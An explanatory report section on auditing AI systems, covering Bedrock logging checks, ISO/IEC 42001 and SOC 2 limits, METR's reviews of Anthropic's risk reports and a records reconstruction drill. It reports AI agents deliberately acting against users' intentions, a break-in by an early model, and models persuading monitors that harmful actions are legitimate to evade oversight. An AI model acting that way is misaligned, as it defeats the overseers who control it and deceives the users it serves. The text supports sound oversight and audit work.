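A rule about logs works only if somebody checks whether companies follow it. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and many smaller companies already pay for audits because their customers demand them. But the word "audit" covers very different activities. A configuration check is a program that reads a platform's settings. A certification auditor reads a company's policies, interviews its staff and samples its records. An external reviewer studies a developer's argument that its models are safe and whatever evidence the developer agrees to share.

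### Checking that Bedrock's log is on

The scanner Prowler has a rule called `bedrock_model_invocation_logging_enabled`. It signs in to a customer's AWS account, reads the invocation-logging settings for each Region and reports a failure where logging is off. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a similar rule called *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled*. This rule also requires the customer to log at least one type of data and to send the records to CloudWatch Logs or to an S3 bucket that isn't public.

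These checks are cheap, and they catch the worst gap, because without the invocation log Bedrock keeps no text for the customer. But a pass describes only the settings at the time of the scan. On 15 April the heater company could pass Datadog's rule with any of these setups:

| Setup | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Logging began on 10 March | Nothing from 1 March |
| The log covers images but not text | No conversations |
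| The company deletes records after 30 days | Nothing from before 16 March |
| The assistant calls bedrock-mantle | None of its calls |
| The assistant uses an inference profile | Possibly a routing name instead of a model version |
| No employee knows how to search the log | The text, after a delay |

Prowler recommends setting a retention period and restricting access to the logs, but its rule tests only whether logging is on.

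A company could learn more by testing the log itself. A scheduled program could send the assistant a harmless question containing a unique code, search the log for that code an hour later, and search again after 60 days. The searches would reveal missing text and early deletion. The question would have to go through the company's whole application, because a call sent straight to Bedrock might use a different address from customers' messages.

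### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside body reads its documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

The standard lists 38 controls, or measures a company can adopt to manage its risks. Under the control on event logs, the company decides at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. Other controls cover technical documentation, monitoring, the origin of data and a plan for telling users about incidents. A company can leave out a control if it explains why in writing.

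The accompanying guidance suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. It lets the company set the retention period according to its needs and policies. Software would probably not have flagged the advice about the vent as out of range. The heater company might therefore satisfy an auditor with a log of times and errors, a written policy and some recent entries, and still have no record of the advice.

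### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 is an American framework under which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the company has designed its controls as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, which includes monitoring systems for unusual activity, responding to incidents, and approving and documenting changes. A company can also choose to include "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, and extends to records of its inputs and outputs. A customer who cares about those records should check whether the report covers this category.

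Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose a company changes its system prompt 200 times in a year and one change skips the required review, as one did at xAI. An auditor who examines 25 changes has a one-in-eight chance of picking that one. The chance is zero if the auditor draws the sample from a list of approved changes, because a change that bypassed the review wouldn't be on it.

SOC 2 reports also list controls that are the customer's responsibility. A cloud company can get a clean report even if thousands of its customers leave invocation logging off, since the customer decides whether to turn it on. The heater company would learn little about its own evidence from its provider's report.

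Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires an auditor to reconstruct a past AI output. Auditors sometimes repeat a control or a calculation to see whether they get the same result, which is called reperformance. This works well for an invoice, but a language model can give a different reply to the same prompt even when nothing is wrong. An auditor could still pick one reply and ask for every record of how it was produced, and a large customer could ask its supplier to include that test in the audit.

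### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Certification audits provide little evidence about whether a model might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic addresses that question in its risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents on site.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text of its report, a critique by its own staff and sample data from its tests. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions that it expected its conclusion to depend on. It also interviewed key employees and asked follow-up questions, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The final version lists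 nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the problems.

| Review | Subject | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk |
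| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Agreed that the risk was low, with limited confidence |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Agreed that the risk was low, but models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The critical verdict in May, which METR (2026) published with its reasons, shows that these reviews don't always endorse the company's conclusion.

A reviewer can't assess an incident that the company hasn't noticed. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had not yet found the January break-in by an early version of that model, later described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The break-in doesn't contradict METR's remark, which concerned public use, but METR had reached its judgment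 without this relevant evidence.

### The examples missing from the public report

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (acting on aims their developer did not intend) was low. They agreed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

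To estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring, Anthropic used a test of how well models can conceal what they are doing. The reviewers thought this was a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it left out tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models used such tactics in later incidents. Some incidents were also consistent with a kind of hidden, situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

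The private version of Anthropic's report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers rated two ways a model might sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items and having people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

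Anthropic had the right to block this review or delete any part of it. That would normally make a favourable conclusion less convincing, because readers might never see an unfavourable one. But Anthropic deleted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

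*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how a public summary can differ from the private evidence. Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close it was to two.

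For its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor without that right might have to publish a conclusion without its main supporting evidence and be unable to tell readers that the evidence had been removed.

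### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Reviewers of a risk report mostly test its argument, while investigators start from something that went wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work.

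The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how each agent's reasoning developed and whether it had tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

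The proposal depends on records as well as cooperation. The table lists the access METR asks for and the records a company must have kept for that access to be useful.

| Access | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | The exact weights and working software to run them |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Every run's transcript, or copies of the environments |
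| Interviews with staff | Change records to check people's memories against |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | The training data, including the model's practice tasks |
| Retraining without part of the data | The data, the training code and preferably an earlier checkpoint |

Developers have several reasons to restrict auditors' access. Details of a model's design or training are valuable to competitors, and evaluators often work with more than one company, so a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to another. Attackers could use some safety information, such as a description of what a monitor misses. Other records contain customers' private conversations or confidential legal advice.

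In October 2026 Anthropic tried to meet these concerns without excluding outsiders. It gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk-assessment team has. The six work separately from the rest of METR, under an enforceable contract. They can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval, but the company can demand that they remove information in agreed categories, and it makes the final decision on what those categories cover. METR can state publicly what access it received and whether it thinks a removal was justified.

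春夏冬 also reports that the arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, the design of the models. That is a reasonable compromise for studying catastrophic risks, but it would not work for an injury like the one in the heater case, where the customer's conversation is the main evidence. Investigators would need the customer's consent, a court order or a contract allowing narrow access to that one conversation.

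### A reconstruction drill

The heater company can test its own records without anyone's permission. It could pick one output from 60 days ago, give an employee one working day to reconstruct it, and score the employee's answers to the six questions an investigator would ask. The output should be 60 days old so that any records the company or its provider deletes after 30 days will already be gone.

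The company should choose the output from an independent source, such as a repair ticket or a customer's email, rather than from its invocation log, which contains only outputs that it saved. The employee should get only what a complainant could supply, such as a name, a date and a rough description of the conversation. Ideally, the employee should not have built the system, because its developers may fill gaps from memory.

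Each answer could earn two points if records fully support it, one if they support part of it and none if they don't support it. The table shows scores for a drill on 15 April about a reply from 14 February. In the last column, the company has kept full-text logs for 90 days, attached a conversation number to each call, saved dated copies of its manuals and stored a second copy of its logs where nobody can overwrite them.

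| Question | Bedrock's defaults | With better records |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the model? | 1: the system prompt, from the code repository | 2: the full request, with manual passages |
| What did the system say or do? | 0 | 2: the reply and any repair ticket |
| Which system produced the output? | 1: the model's name, but not which call | 1: the model and settings, but not the provider's servers |
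| How was that version made? | 0 | 0 |
| Who changed what, and when? | 1: cloud settings and the prompt, but not the manuals | 2: all three |
| Can an outsider trust the record? | 1: the audit log only | 2: the audit log and the protected copy |
| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **9** |

The three points still missing depend on the provider. The company could ask now what the provider keeps about each model version and for how long, instead of finding out during a lawsuit.

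A single drill can easily miss a problem. If the company can't recover 20% of its outputs, one drill has a 20% chance of revealing this, while ten drills have an 89% chance. Even ten successes don't prove that the records are complete, because a 26% failure rate would still produce ten successes about one time in 20.

Each drill also means reading a real customer's conversation. To protect privacy, the company could instead have an employee pose as a customer and ask a colleague to find the chat 60 days later, but this tests only the kinds of conversation the employee thinks of. Using both planted and real conversations would reveal more, with tight limits on who reads the real ones.

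Other industries already run similar exercises. Under BRCGS, a food-safety standard that many supermarket suppliers follow, a factory must test at least once a year whether it can trace a product back to its ingredients and forward to its customers. The trace should take no more than four hours. Many computing departments also practise restoring data from backups, because an untested backup may turn out to be empty.

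In AI, METR did part of such a drill when it traced a random sample of messages to OpenAI's transcripts, though it did this after an attack and not to test whether OpenAI was prepared for one. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident through an accidental test of the same kind, when a request for records exposed a set of transcripts that its earlier search had missed. A drill would have been very unlikely to sample the January break-in itself, which was one run among more than 100,000. But if Anthropic had drawn a few dozen runs from an independent list and searched for each transcript, it might well have noticed that the set was missing.
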